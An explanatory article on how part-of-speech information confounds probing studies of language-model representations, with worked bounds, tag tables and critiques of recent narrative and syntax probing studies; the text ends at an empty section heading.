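# Part of speech as a confound in probing studies, and the part-of-speech-only baseline

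## Probes, parts of speech and annotation labels

A language model converts text into vectors, long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody assigns in advance. Researchers run probing studies to find out what information these vectors carry. They collect the vectors that a model computes for a set of words, attach a label such as "character" or "place" to each word, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on words outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the model encodes the labeled property.

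That conclusion can be wrong when the label correlates with part of speech, the grammatical class of a word in its sentence (such as noun, verb or preposition). The vectors encode part of speech very clearly, so a probe can predict the label from grammatical class alone, and its score is then weak evidence about the concept the researchers meant to study. This problem is the part-of-speech confound. To check for it, researchers can train a second classifier on the same labels using only each word's part of speech, which is called a part-of-speech-only baseline. Few published studies have done so.

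### From text to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed table, so every occurrence of *before* starts with the same vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a small network transforms the result. Each layer produces one vector per token, but now the vector for *before* differs from sentence to sentence. Researchers call this vector the token's representation at that layer. The term leaves open what the vector stands for, if anything.

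BERT, which Google released in 2018, is still the standard model to study. Its base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that BERT alone accounts for 30% of the individual results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. BERT computes each vector from the words on both sides of the token. GPT-type models use only the token and what precedes it, although a word's grammatical class sometimes depends on what comes next.

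Labels usually apply to words, while vectors represent tokens, so a study needs a rule for words that the tokeniser has split. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1, used the vector of the last fragment. Other studies average the fragments' vectors.

### Training a probe

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022) is the standard critical account of probing. A language model $f$ represents an input $x$ at layer $l$ as $f_l(x)$. A probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, and researchers train and test it on a dataset of inputs with known values of $z$. The model is frozen, so training adjusts only the probe's parameters.

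In the most common design the probe is linear. With $h = f_l(x)$ for the vector of one token, it computes the probability of each label $c$ out of $K$ labels as

$$P(y = c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(W_c^\top h + b_c)}{\sum_{c'=1}^{K} \exp(W_{c'}^\top h + b_{c'})}$$

Each label has its own list of weights $W_c$ and a constant $b_c$. To score a label, the probe multiplies each number in the vector by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds the constant. The softmax function above turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of $-\log P(y_i \mid h_i)$ over the training tokens. For five labels and BERT's 768 dimensions, the probe has 3,845 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the model's roughly 110 million, but still enough to memorise some individual words. Control tasks measure this memorisation by keeping the same inputs and giving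 each word type a fixed random label.

Belinkov traces the approach to 2015 work on static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Its best-known early application to contextual models is edge probing. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) recast eight tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), as predicting a label for one or two spans of a sentence. They froze four models, including BERT, and trained a small two-layer network on the vectors inside the spans. They also trained the same network on the models' context-free word vectors to measure how well word identity alone predicts the labels.

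On part of speech, the word-only version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how many predictions are right and how many true cases the probe finds) of 88.4, against about 97 for BERT-base with context. On named entities, the word-only version scored 90.9 and BERT-base with context scored 96.2. Tenney and colleagues did not run a part-of-speech-only baseline, but their word-only baseline is similar, and it shows that much of the 96.2 does not depend on context.

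### What a high score is taken to mean

Graichen and colleagues use part of speech to illustrate the standard inference that if a classifier can recover the part of speech of the input words from a layer, then that layer encodes part of speech. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they coded, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though publication bias may inflate that share. Belinkov found that researchers had taken good scores as evidence of the "quality" of the representations, their "readability" or the "extractability" of a property, often without defining these terms. Some also concluded that the score explained how the model does its own task.

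Three claims need to be distinguished here. The weakest is that the label can be decoded, meaning that vectors and labels are statistically dependent, strongly enough for this kind of probe to predict the labels of new words. A good test score directly supports that claim. Some writers would already call this representation. *Use and usability*, a 2026 paper on what various sciences mean by the word, describes a least restrictive sense in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Its example is heart rate as a representation of excitement.

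Most readers of a probing paper will take the claim that a model represents a concept to mean that the vectors track the concept itself and not merely something that accompanies it in the data. Accuracy cannot establish this, and Klein (2026) gives a short proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a nuisance attribute, each either 0 or 1. One score, $s_1$, equals $T$. The other adds a fraction of the nuisance: $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, where $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. When $T = 1$, $s_2$ is at least 1, and when $T = 0$, it is at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive case above every negative one, so both get a perfect result on a test of how well they separate the classes. But $s_2$ also changes when $N$ changes and $T$ stays the same.

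Klein found the same thing in trained probes. In restaurant reviews sampled so that opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time, several probes for "service" on the model Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent in accuracy. Editing only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. None of Klein's nuisance attributes was part of speech, but the algebra is the same whatever attribute $N$ is.

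Philosophers tend to require more than decodability before saying that a model's vectors represent a property. Harding's (2023) criteria, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts, require that the vectors carry information about the property, that the model use this information for its task, and that the vectors be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also requires more than decodability, but it rejects the misrepresentation requirement and argues that tying the criteria to a particular task makes them less general.

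The claim that the model uses the information is also the hardest to support with a probe, because the probe is trained separately and plays no part in the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that vectors can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that syntax probe scores across 32 models did not predict the models' ability to prefer grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. But Belinkov's review includes a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties that were easier to extract were associated with predictions consistent with those properties.

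The part-of-speech confound breaks the step from decoding to representing. Even a perfect answer to it would leave the question of use open.

Belinkov's practical advice starts with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. Judging whether that score is high or low requires a lower bound (what a trivial method achieves) and an upper bound (such as human performance or the best known system). The review lists several lower bounds used in published work: always guessing the most common label, probing simpler word vectors, and probing a model with random weights. It does not list a classifier given only part-of-speech tags. Belinkov's criticism seems to have had an effect, since Graichen and colleagues count 27 probing studies of BERT-type models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, though they link the drop to the paper only tentatively.

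### Part-of-speech tags

A tagset is a fixed list of grammatical classes. The one in widest use across languages comes from Universal Dependencies, a community project that publishes treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotation. *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) puts the collection at 319 treebanks in 179 languages. Its tagset has 17 tags, and as Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, explain, a language may leave some of them unused but may not add its own. Here is an English sentence with its tags:

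| She | left | London | before | the | storm | because | he | was | tired | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRON | VERB | PROPN | ADP | DET | NOUN | SCONJ | PRON | AUX | ADJ | PUNCT |

PRON stands for pronoun, PROPN for proper noun (a name), ADP for adposition (in English, a preposition), DET for determiner, SCONJ for subordinating conjunction and AUX for auxiliary verb.

The tag for *before* depends on its surroundings. In the sentence above, it introduces a noun phrase, *the storm*. In *before the storm broke*, it introduces a clause, and Universal Dependencies' *SCONJ* guideline for English prescribes the tag SCONJ. In *she had left before*, it is an adverb, tagged ADV. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for one small English collection list *before* seven times as ADP, five times as SCONJ and twice as ADV. A tag therefore carries a little information about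 the sentence as well as the word, and a list that gives each word only one tag will mislabel some occurrences.

Tags also carry some meaning. In Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, a proper noun is the name of a specific individual, place or object, and nouns typically denote a person, place, thing, animal or idea. A label about people will therefore legitimately overlap with some tags. But the classes are broad. *London* and *Mary* are both tagged PROPN, which doesn't distinguish places from people.

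How broad the part-of-speech categories are depends on the tagset. *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (2011), an ancestor of the present list, had twelve. The Penn Treebank, an older English corpus, uses the single tag IN for both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, so *before* has the same tag in *before the storm* and *before the storm broke*. CLAWS7, used in several large English corpora, has 137 tags, some of them for individual words such as *of*. Tagging this fine gives a part-of-speech-only baseline some information about word identity too.

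Probes easily find this information in a model's vectors. Tenney and colleagues reported a score of 97 for BERT, and Li and Subramani used linear probes to predict inflection (tense, number, degree of comparison) with accuracies of 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer of the English models they tested. Inflection is a finer distinction than part of speech, but tense belongs to verbs and degree mostly to adjectives, so if inflection can be read from a vector, part of speech usually can be too.

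### Codebooks

The labels in a probing study come from an annotation scheme, which is a set of labels with rules for assigning them, written down in a codebook. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) used a codebook typical of small projects in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*. It specifies how to split the text into sentences and tokens (*in front of* counts as one token), defines each label with examples, and has a label, "others", for every token that matches no definition. A language model first applied these rules, and the researchers then checked each token by hand.

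A codebook has to turn a concept into rules that an annotator can apply word by word. Literary theory may define a character as an agent who acts and perceives over the course of a story, but a token-labelling scheme marks words such as *Mr. Bennet* or *he*. The probe learns only from these labels, so it can use any regularities the rules introduce as well as the concept itself.

### Accuracy, macro recall and the majority baseline

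Accuracy is the share of all tokens that the probe labels correctly. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the rest, as "others" usually is in running text. For example, the test set of Bei and colleagues has 1,527 tokens: 1,071 "others", 353 "character", 54 "time", 41 "space" and 8 "causality". A program that always predicts "others" would be 70.1% accurate on this set. The accuracy from always predicting the most frequent label is called the majority baseline.

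A classifier that labels every "others" and "character" token correctly but never recognises the remaining three categories (time, space and causality) would still get 1,424 tokens right and score 93.3%.

Macro recall exposes this. Recall for one class is the share of its tokens that the classifier finds, and macro recall averages the classes with equal weight:

$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\text{tokens of class } c \text{ labelled correctly}}{\text{all tokens of class } c}$$

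The imagined classifier has a recall of 1 on two classes and 0 on three, so its macro recall is 0.40. The majority baseline gets 0.20. A drawback of macro recall is that the eight "causality" tokens count for as much as the 1,071 "others" tokens, so getting one more "causality" token right raises it by 2.5 percentage points.

Class weighting deals with the same imbalance during training. Left alone, a probe can reduce its average error most cheaply by favouring the common label. The usual remedy multiplies the error on each token of class $c$ by

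$$w_c = \frac{N}{K \cdot N_c}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens and $N_c$ the number in that class. Since $N_c \cdot w_c = N/K$ for every class, all classes then have the same total weight. In the training set of Bei and colleagues, with 17 "causality" tokens out of 3,561, a "causality" token weighs 41.89 and an "others" token 0.28. Weighting cannot make up for having only 17 examples. Nor does it, or macro recall, offer any protection against the part-of-speech confound, because a rare label can follow word class as closely as a common one.

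### A label that follows word class

Suppose a codebook asks annotators to mark every word that refers to a person in the story as "character". In the sentence about the storm, they would mark *she* and *he*. Over a whole novel, most of the marked words will be pronouns and names. In Bei and colleagues' annotations of the opening chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*, pronouns and names make up 79% of the "character" tokens.

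A rule that uses only the tags could label every PRON and PROPN "character". It would identify both people in the sentence, and its one mistake would be *London*. A probe on BERT's vectors could give the same answers by detecting whatever marks a vector as belonging to a pronoun or a name. The probe would score well on the test set, and nobody could tell it apart from a probe that detects something about characters by looking at the score alone.

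## How a label becomes predictable from part of speech

A rule that uses only part-of-speech tags can predict a label for several reasons. The codebook may require annotators to sort words by grammatical function. The designers of the label set may have made separate lists of labels for nouns and verbs. Or people may tend to express the concept with one class of word, even though the scheme doesn't mention word class.

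### Labels assigned by grammatical function

The narrative codebook of Bei and colleagues shows how a label can unintentionally become predictable from part of speech. Because annotators label one token at a time, the codebook ties prepositions such as *into* to "space" and pronouns to "character". They pointed out that this link exists regardless of what BERT has learned, and called for a part-of-speech-only baseline but did not run one.

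The link is weak in places, because one preposition can have several functions. In their data, *for* is labeled "causality" in one exclamation from *Pride and Prejudice* and "others" in another with the same structure.

A label's definition can also include part-of-speech tags. Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, probed for whole parse trees by giving each word a label that locates its head, the word it depends on. Some published encodings describe the head's position by part of speech, as in "the second verb to the left". Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues avoided these encodings because labels that depend on tags would make the result less clear.

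### Separate label sets for nouns and verbs

WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, sorts its nouns into 26 broad categories, called supersenses, and its verbs into 15. The noun supersenses include person, food and communication, and the verb supersenses include motion, perception and a separate communication category. So *report* gets different labels as a noun and as a verb, even when both describe the same act.

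If a researcher pools the two lists into one task with 41 labels, 390 of the 820 possible label pairs combine a noun category with a verb category. A probe can tell the labels in each of those pairs apart by part of speech alone. A single accuracy figure for the pooled task would mix these easy distinctions with harder ones between categories of the same part of speech, such as food and furniture.

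Separating noun supersenses from verb supersenses mostly stops part of speech from predicting the label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran them as separate tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which tracked when 12 properties become decodable during the training of two Pythia models. Within the noun task, the distinction between common and proper nouns can still help predict the label, since names will mostly be labelled as people, places or groups. They corrected their scores with a control task, which addresses memorised words, but not with a tag-only classifier.

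Other schemes cut across word classes. Semantic tags, for example, label every word by what it contributes to the meaning of the sentence. They separate names of people from names of places, and past events from present ones. The Penn Treebank's verb tags make much the same distinction between past and present, so a fine-grained part-of-speech tagset can still predict part of the scheme.

### Concepts that usually appear as one word class

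A named entity is, roughly, a specific person, place or organisation that a text mentions by name. These names are usually proper nouns, so the tag PROPN is a good predictor of the named-entity label. OntoNotes, a widely used annotated corpus, also counts dates and numbers as entities, so *two* and *last week* qualify even though they contain no proper noun.

How much tags help identify named entities depends on what the entities are compared with. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained probes to distinguish named entities from randomly chosen noun phrases that were not entities. This removes the trivial contrast between names and verbs. But most non-entity noun phrases have a common noun or a pronoun as their head, so tags should still separate many of them from names. On BERT-large, the probes were right 88% to 96% of the time, depending on their settings.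 The study's lexical baseline used BERT's context-free vectors, not tags, so it is unknown how much of that accuracy a tag-only classifier would reach.

Tags cannot explain another result of the same experiment as easily. Michael and colleagues' probe sorted the entities into groups without seeing any entity types. With ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, one group corresponded closely to people. The tag PROPN covers both people and places, so ELMo's vectors must contain a finer distinction than the tag does. BERT's groups, however, put people together with countries and nationalities.

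### From vector to tag to label

A probe can exploit the link between a label and part of speech only if the vectors contain part of speech in a form the probe can use, which they do. In *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, Kuznetsov (2021) trained linear probes on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, and the probes predicted part of speech with 97% accuracy in both English and German. On the same architecture with random weights, accuracy was 40% in English and 26% in German. On four English treebanks with Universal Dependencies tags, probes on the trained model's vectors reached 95% to 97% accuracy.

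Part of speech also stands out in analyses that don't use a probe. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) clustered the vectors from each layer of seven transformers into 1,000 groups, without using labels. They then counted a group as matching a human-assigned label if at least 90% of its words had that label. In all seven models, more groups matched part-of-speech tags than semantic tags. Part-of-speech tags matched a quarter of the groups in multilingual BERT, while semantic tags matched at most 16% in any model.

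Training rewards the probe only for correct labels, so its weights come to rely on whatever reduces the error, including differences between word classes. The probe can use these differences without ever producing a part-of-speech tag. Small datasets may increase this reliance. In Kuznetsov's experiments, the part-of-speech probe stopped improving after 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, while probes for two detailed sets of semantic roles were still improving.

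A simple bound shows how high a score this shortcut guarantees. Let $T$ be a token's true tag, $\hat{T}$ the tag decoded from its vector and $Y$ its label, and let $r$ be a rule that assigns one label to each tag. Suppose the rule gives the wrong label on a share $e$ of tokens when it has the true tags, and the decoded tag is wrong on a share $d$. The combined classifier outputs $r(\hat{T})$. It is certainly right when the decoded tag is correct and the rule works for that token, so it can fail only where at least one of the two steps fails:

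$$P\big(r(\hat{T}) \neq Y\big) \le P\big(r(T) \neq Y\big) + P\big(\hat{T} \neq T\big) = e + d$$

Its accuracy is therefore at least $1 - e - d$. If a tag rule is wrong on 10% of tokens and a probe can decode tags with 4% error, the probe can reach at least 86% accuracy without any information about the concept beyond what the tags carry. The true figure is usually higher, because $e + d$ double-counts tokens that fail at both steps and because many tagging errors don't change the predicted label. For example, confusing a name with a pronoun has no effect if the rule assigns both to "character".

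The bound applies to overall accuracy, and both error rates can be much higher than average on a rare label. But the same argument works within a single class. If $e_c$ and $d_c$ are the two error rates among tokens of class $c$, recall for that class is at least $1 - e_c - d_c$. Averaging over classes gives a bound on macro recall.

The bound assumes a classifier that can carry out both steps, and a linear probe cannot always do so. For example, if each vector is a single number and three equally common tags sit at −1, 0 and 1, a linear probe with three outputs can identify all three tags. But if the two outer tags share label A and the middle tag has label B, a linear probe for the two labels has only one cut-off point, so it gets at most two thirds of the tokens right, even though $e$ and $d$ are both zero.

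BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, which is enough for a linear probe to group the 17 tags in any way, provided that each tag's vectors lie tightly around a centre and the centres are not unusually aligned. Real vectors are more scattered, so the bound is a good guide for a linear probe but is not guaranteed to hold. A probe with a hidden layer, like the one Tenney and colleagues used, can form such groupings much more easily.

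### When word class belongs to the concept

For some concepts, grammatical class is part of the concept itself, so the link between label and part of speech is constitutive rather than a confound. A useful test is whether the label could vary independently of part of speech without changing the concept.

The "character" label and part of speech can clearly vary separately. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr. Bennet promises to visit the rich young men of the neighbourhood once there are twenty of them. *Twenty* here refers to people, and Bei and colleagues mention it as a case where grammatical form and narrative function do not match. Conversely, the *it* in the novel's first sentence is a pronoun that refers to nobody. Being a character does not depend on being a pronoun, so the link between the two is a confound.

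In English, only verbs and auxiliaries can have past tense, so a tense probe that detects verbs has found part of the concept. It is more interesting to test whether the probe can tell past from present among verbs, but the part-of-speech baseline for that test depends on the tagset. Universal Dependencies part-of-speech tags do not distinguish *saw* from *sees*. The Penn Treebank has a separate tag for past-tense verbs, so a baseline with Penn tags would succeed because its input contains the answer.

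Some linguists define verbs by meaning, as words for actions and processes, which would make the link between events and verbs at least partly a matter of definition. Others define verbs by form, as the words that take tense and agree with a subject. On that view, the overlap is a strong correlation with many exceptions. For example, *arrival* and *storm* are nouns for events, and *belong* is a verb for a state. Researchers who probe for events can leave this question open if they report the score within each word class as well as overall, because separating *arrival* from *table*, both nouns, takes more than detecting a verb.

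An annotation scheme can also settle such a question by definition. Universal Dependencies has a relation called "nominal subject", so the category of the subject is part of the label. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, a variant of the scheme, uses the label "subject" without specifying the category. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, warn against mistaking theoretical choices of this kind for scientific fact.

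When part of speech is a confound, the accuracy that a tag-only classifier achieves is no evidence for the concept, but when the link is constitutive, subtracting that accuracy would remove part of what the researcher wanted to find.

### How the annotation scheme shapes the finding

If labels reflect the assumptions of their scheme, changing the scheme should change the probing result even when the text and the model stay the same. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) tested this in *A Matter of Framing* with semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. Their probes predicted a word's role from its vector and the vector of the verb it depends on.

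They used three schemes. PropBank numbers the roles and stays close to syntax. VerbNet has about 30 general roles and groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour. FrameNet groups verbs by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. The table shows how each scheme labels *Mary bought a car* and gives the English results for multilingual BERT, which Kuznetsov later reported alongside results for an untrained version of the model.

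| Scheme | *Mary* / *a car* | Labels in the task | Accuracy, trained model | Accuracy, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | A0 / A1 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| VerbNet | Agent / Theme | 23 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| FrameNet | Buyer / Goods | 189 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Trained BERT scores highest on PropBank roles, but training raises that score by only 29 percentage points, compared with 47 for VerbNet and 74 for FrameNet. This is partly because five labels are easier to guess than 189. Even so, PropBank gives the weakest evidence that the model learned anything about roles. The untrained model is not a part-of-speech-only baseline, and neither study's role-labelling comparison included one.

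Kuznetsov and Gurevych focused more on which layers held the information. Their probe learned a weight for each layer, separately for the verb and for the dependent word. For the dependent word, the weights under PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet all resembled those of probes for part of speech and syntactic relations. For English verbs, the PropBank probe drew on the layers used for syntax, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew on lower layers that mostly hold word identity. A researcher using only one scheme would therefore have concluded that role information about verbs sits with syntax if the scheme was PropBank, but with vocabulary if it was FrameNet.

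In the German data, however, the PropBank verbs behaved like FrameNet verbs. Kuznetsov attributes this to the corpus, whose PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet annotations. The objects of the German verbs for *welcome*, *criticise* and *regret* all have the role Arg3 because the three verbs once shared a FrameNet category, while the object of *defend* has Arg1. Two datasets that nominally use the same scheme can therefore contain different regularities for a probe to learn. Kuznetsov recommends that every probing study state both the scheme and its implementation, and test more than one scheme where possible.

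Kulmizev and colleagues found a similar effect in syntax that depends directly on word class. Universal Dependencies attaches prepositions and auxiliaries to the content words around them, whereas the surface-syntactic variant makes them heads. They trained probes to recover both kinds of tree from BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. On average, the BERT probes attached up to 4 percentage points more words correctly under Universal Dependencies. In Italian and Japanese the gap exceeded 10 points in some layers, but in Basque and Turkish the probes did better on the surface-syntactic trees in many layers. Fully trained parsers did almost equally well on the two schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so neither is simply harder to learn.

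*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) attributes the gap to several causes, including tree shape, probe type, tokenisation and morphology, so the gap doesn't show that BERT "prefers" one theory of grammar. Changing the scheme also doesn't always make a clear difference. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compared dependency trees with constituent trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases, and found no clear evidence that the vectors suited either better.

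### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison of roles on current models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) used PropBank-style roles assigned by an automatic labeller, which adds the risk that a probe learns the labeller's quirks. Research on discourse relations, such as cause or contrast between sentences, is moving towards merging annotation schemes. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) combined four frameworks across 13 languages, and *Discursive Circuits* (2025) mapped 17 relations from one framework onto nine from another. Merging makes datasets comparable but hides any effect of the original scheme.

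The closest test on newer models is Chen and Chin's (2026) *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, which examined whether models represent distinctions that the Universal Dependencies scheme leaves out. They trained probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to predict how many steps apart two words are in a Universal Dependencies tree. They then applied the probes to questions such as *What did she see him eat?* and to versions with *expect him to eat* or *think he ate* instead. The scheme puts the person eating one step from the verb in all three versions. In most layers of all 13 models, however, the measured distance was shorter for *think he ate* than for *see him eat*, and longer for *expect him to eat*.

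These two words have the same tags, PRON and VERB, in every version, so the coarse tagset cannot explain the difference. But the words change from *him* to *he* and from *eat* to *ate*, and Penn tags would distinguish *eat* from *ate*. To control for these changes, Chen and Chin kept the sentence unchanged and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb (*see*, *expect* or *think*) with one from another version of the sentence. This shifted the distances in the way their theory predicts in 8 of the 13 models. The result is good evidence that a probe trained on one scheme can understate what a model encodes, just as a label tied to word class can overstate it.

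### Checking the labels before training a probe

A researcher can find most of these problems without a model, starting with the codebook. Its definitions may name word classes ("mark prepositions of place"), restrict a label to one class, or illustrate it only with examples from one class. A list of trigger words also makes a label predictable from part of speech if all the words on it are, for example, conjunctions.

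The next step is to tabulate labels against part-of-speech tags for every token in the dataset. The figures below are invented and assume a codebook with three labels and a text of 1,000 tokens.

| Tag | character | place | others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRON | 110 | 0 | 40 | 150 |
| PROPN | 60 | 25 | 5 | 90 |
| ADP | 0 | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| NOUN | 30 | 20 | 110 | 160 |
| All other tags | 0 | 0 | 480 | 480 |
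| Total | 200 | 115 | 685 | 1,000 |

The best rule gives each tag its most frequent label. The largest numbers in each row (110, 60, 70, 110 and 480) add up to 830 correct tokens, so $e$ is 0.17. Always guessing "others" would get 685 tokens right. With a tag-decoding error of 5%, the bound guarantees at least 78% accuracy from part of speech alone. The rule's macro recall is 0.77, compared with 0.33 for always guessing "others". Entropy measures can summarise the same table in one number.

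The rule predicts a label from a tag, so it depends on how each tag's tokens are divided among the labels. Published tables often show the reverse, which is how each label's tokens are divided among the tags. Here, 85% of "character" tokens are pronouns or names, but only 73% of the pronouns are labelled "character". Calculating $e$ requires the row total for each tag, including the tokens labelled "others". Bei and colleagues published the tags for their four narrative labels but not for "others", so readers cannot calculate $e$ from their figures.

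The most useful cells are those where the rule fails, such as the 30 nouns that are characters and the 40 pronouns that are not. On these tokens, a probe that follows word class and a probe that follows the concept make different predictions. If there are only a few such tokens, no analysis of the probe's score on that dataset will show which one it follows, and the researcher needs to collect more before training a probe.

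## Recent studies whose labels follow grammatical category

Three probing studies from 2026 use labels that closely follow word class. Bei and colleagues' codebook sorts single words by their role in the sentence. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) found their example sentences by searching two corpora for sequences of part-of-speech tags. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) assigned "semantic" labels with rules that separate numbers, function words and punctuation from other words. None of these researchers ran a part-of-speech-only baseline, so readers have to estimate from the published details how much of each probe's success could come from word class.

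### Narrative labels in *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei and colleagues annotated the first five chapters of the novel (5,088 tokens), ran the text through the base version of BERT, and used only the vectors from the final layer. Where the tokeniser split a word, or the codebook treated a phrase as one token, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They trained a class-weighted linear probe on 70% of the tokens and tested it on the rest.

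The probe reached 94% accuracy and a macro recall of 0.83. The table gives the results for each label and the most common tags of its tokens. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a label that are correct.

| Label | Tokens | Share | Precision | Recall | Most common tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| others | 3,570 | 70.1% | 0.97 | 0.96 | not published |
| character | 1,177 | 23.1% | 0.98 | 0.97 | PRON 59.9%, PROPN 18.9% |
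| time | 179 | 3.5% | 0.75 | 0.80 | SCONJ, ADV, ADP, NOUN 11.2%, DET 10.6% |
| space | 137 | 2.7% | 0.53 | 0.66 | ADP 43.1%, NOUN 16.8%, PROPN 10.9% |
| causality | 25 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.75 | SCONJ, ADV, ADP |

Pronouns and adpositions, the most common tags for "character" and "space", are closed classes, small sets of words that rarely gain new members. Such classes are especially easy to read from a model's vectors. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a long list of features, most of them inactive. Probes on these features recovered closed-class tags more easily than tags for more varied or rarer classes, although they also recovered nouns and verbs fairly well.

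The "causality" label is the most extreme case. Its 25 tokens come from seven words: *for* (11 times), *therefore* (6), *because* (3), *since* (2), and *consequently*, *thereby* and *so* (once each). All seven are conjunctions, adverbs or prepositions. The probe found six of the eight causality tokens in the test set and wrongly gave the label to about six other tokens.

Bei and colleagues warn that the probe may have learned these particular words rather than a general notion of cause. They also note that *for* is often labelled "others", so recognising its causal uses takes some sensitivity to context. That is a fair point, but eight test tokens are very little evidence of such sensitivity.

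When the probe mislabels a token from one of the rare classes, it usually predicts "others", a pattern that Bei and colleagues call "boundary leakage". This happened to 19% of "time" tokens, 29% of "space" tokens and 25% of "causality" tokens. They think the probe defaults to the common label when the context is weak or ambiguous.

Word class could produce the same pattern. A text of this length contains several hundred prepositions, and only about 60 of them have the label "space". A probe that detected prepositions and little else would miss some "space" tokens and wrongly give the label to many other prepositions. The probe made both kinds of error, and about 24 of the 51 tokens it labelled "space" had a different label. A breakdown of those 24 by part of speech would help to decide between the explanations, but the study doesn't include one. Inconsistent annotation may add to the errors,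 since the annotators sometimes labelled *into the neighbourhood* as one "space" token and sometimes split it up.

Bei and colleagues also grouped the vectors of the 1,518 narrative tokens into 12 clusters without using the labels. The clusters barely matched the narrative categories, with an agreement score of 0.081 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. "Character" tokens dominated 11 of the 12 clusters, as expected given that they make up 78% of the tokens. The researchers attribute the spread of "character" tokens partly to their varied grammar, but they don't report comparing the clusters with part-of-speech tags, which could have tested this explanation.

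### Why the random-vector control does not settle the matter

As a control, Bei and colleagues replaced every BERT vector with 768 random numbers that had the same overall spread as BERT's, kept the labels, and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to 47%, and they concluded that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

The control rules out the possibility that a linear probe could score 94% on any vectors of this size. But the random vectors contain no information about their tokens, so two occurrences of *she* get unrelated vectors, and so do two prepositions. Vectors that recorded only each token's part of speech would easily beat this control. The gap between 47% and 94% therefore reflects whatever BERT encodes about narrative together with what it encodes about word identity and word class. A control task would instead have tested how much the probe memorises.

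The control's 47% also makes the gap look larger than it should, because it is well below the majority baseline of 70.1%. Class weighting removes the advantage of predicting the common label, so a probe that can learn nothing from its vectors spreads its predictions across the labels. The real probe beats the majority baseline by 24 percentage points, about half its lead over the control.

A further problem is that the researchers assigned individual tokens to the training and test sets at random, preserving only the label proportions. About 705 of the "character" tokens are pronouns, and English has only a few dozen pronoun forms, so nearly every pronoun in the test set also occurs in the training set. Words from the same sentence can also end up in both sets, and BERT's vectors mix in information from neighbouring words. The test therefore measures only how well the probe does on more tokens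 from the same five chapters, which leaves open whether it would recognise characters in another book.

Later research on narrative avoided this problem by keeping each story within a single data split. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next. The event labels covered changes within a character, between characters or in the story world. For each model, they used 300 stories for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

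Jung and colleagues' results also depend on the baseline. In all four models, the probes predicted event types at least four events ahead better than a constant guess based on how common each type is. But the probes significantly outperformed classifiers given embeddings (vectors from a separate model) of the same text only for the next event. Jung and colleagues labelled events, which usually span whole sentences, so a single word's part of speech is a less obvious shortcut than in token labelling. They did not rerun the *Pride and Prejudice* study, and no published follow-up appears to have run the part-of-speech-only baseline that Bei and colleagues called for.

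### How far a simple tag rule could get

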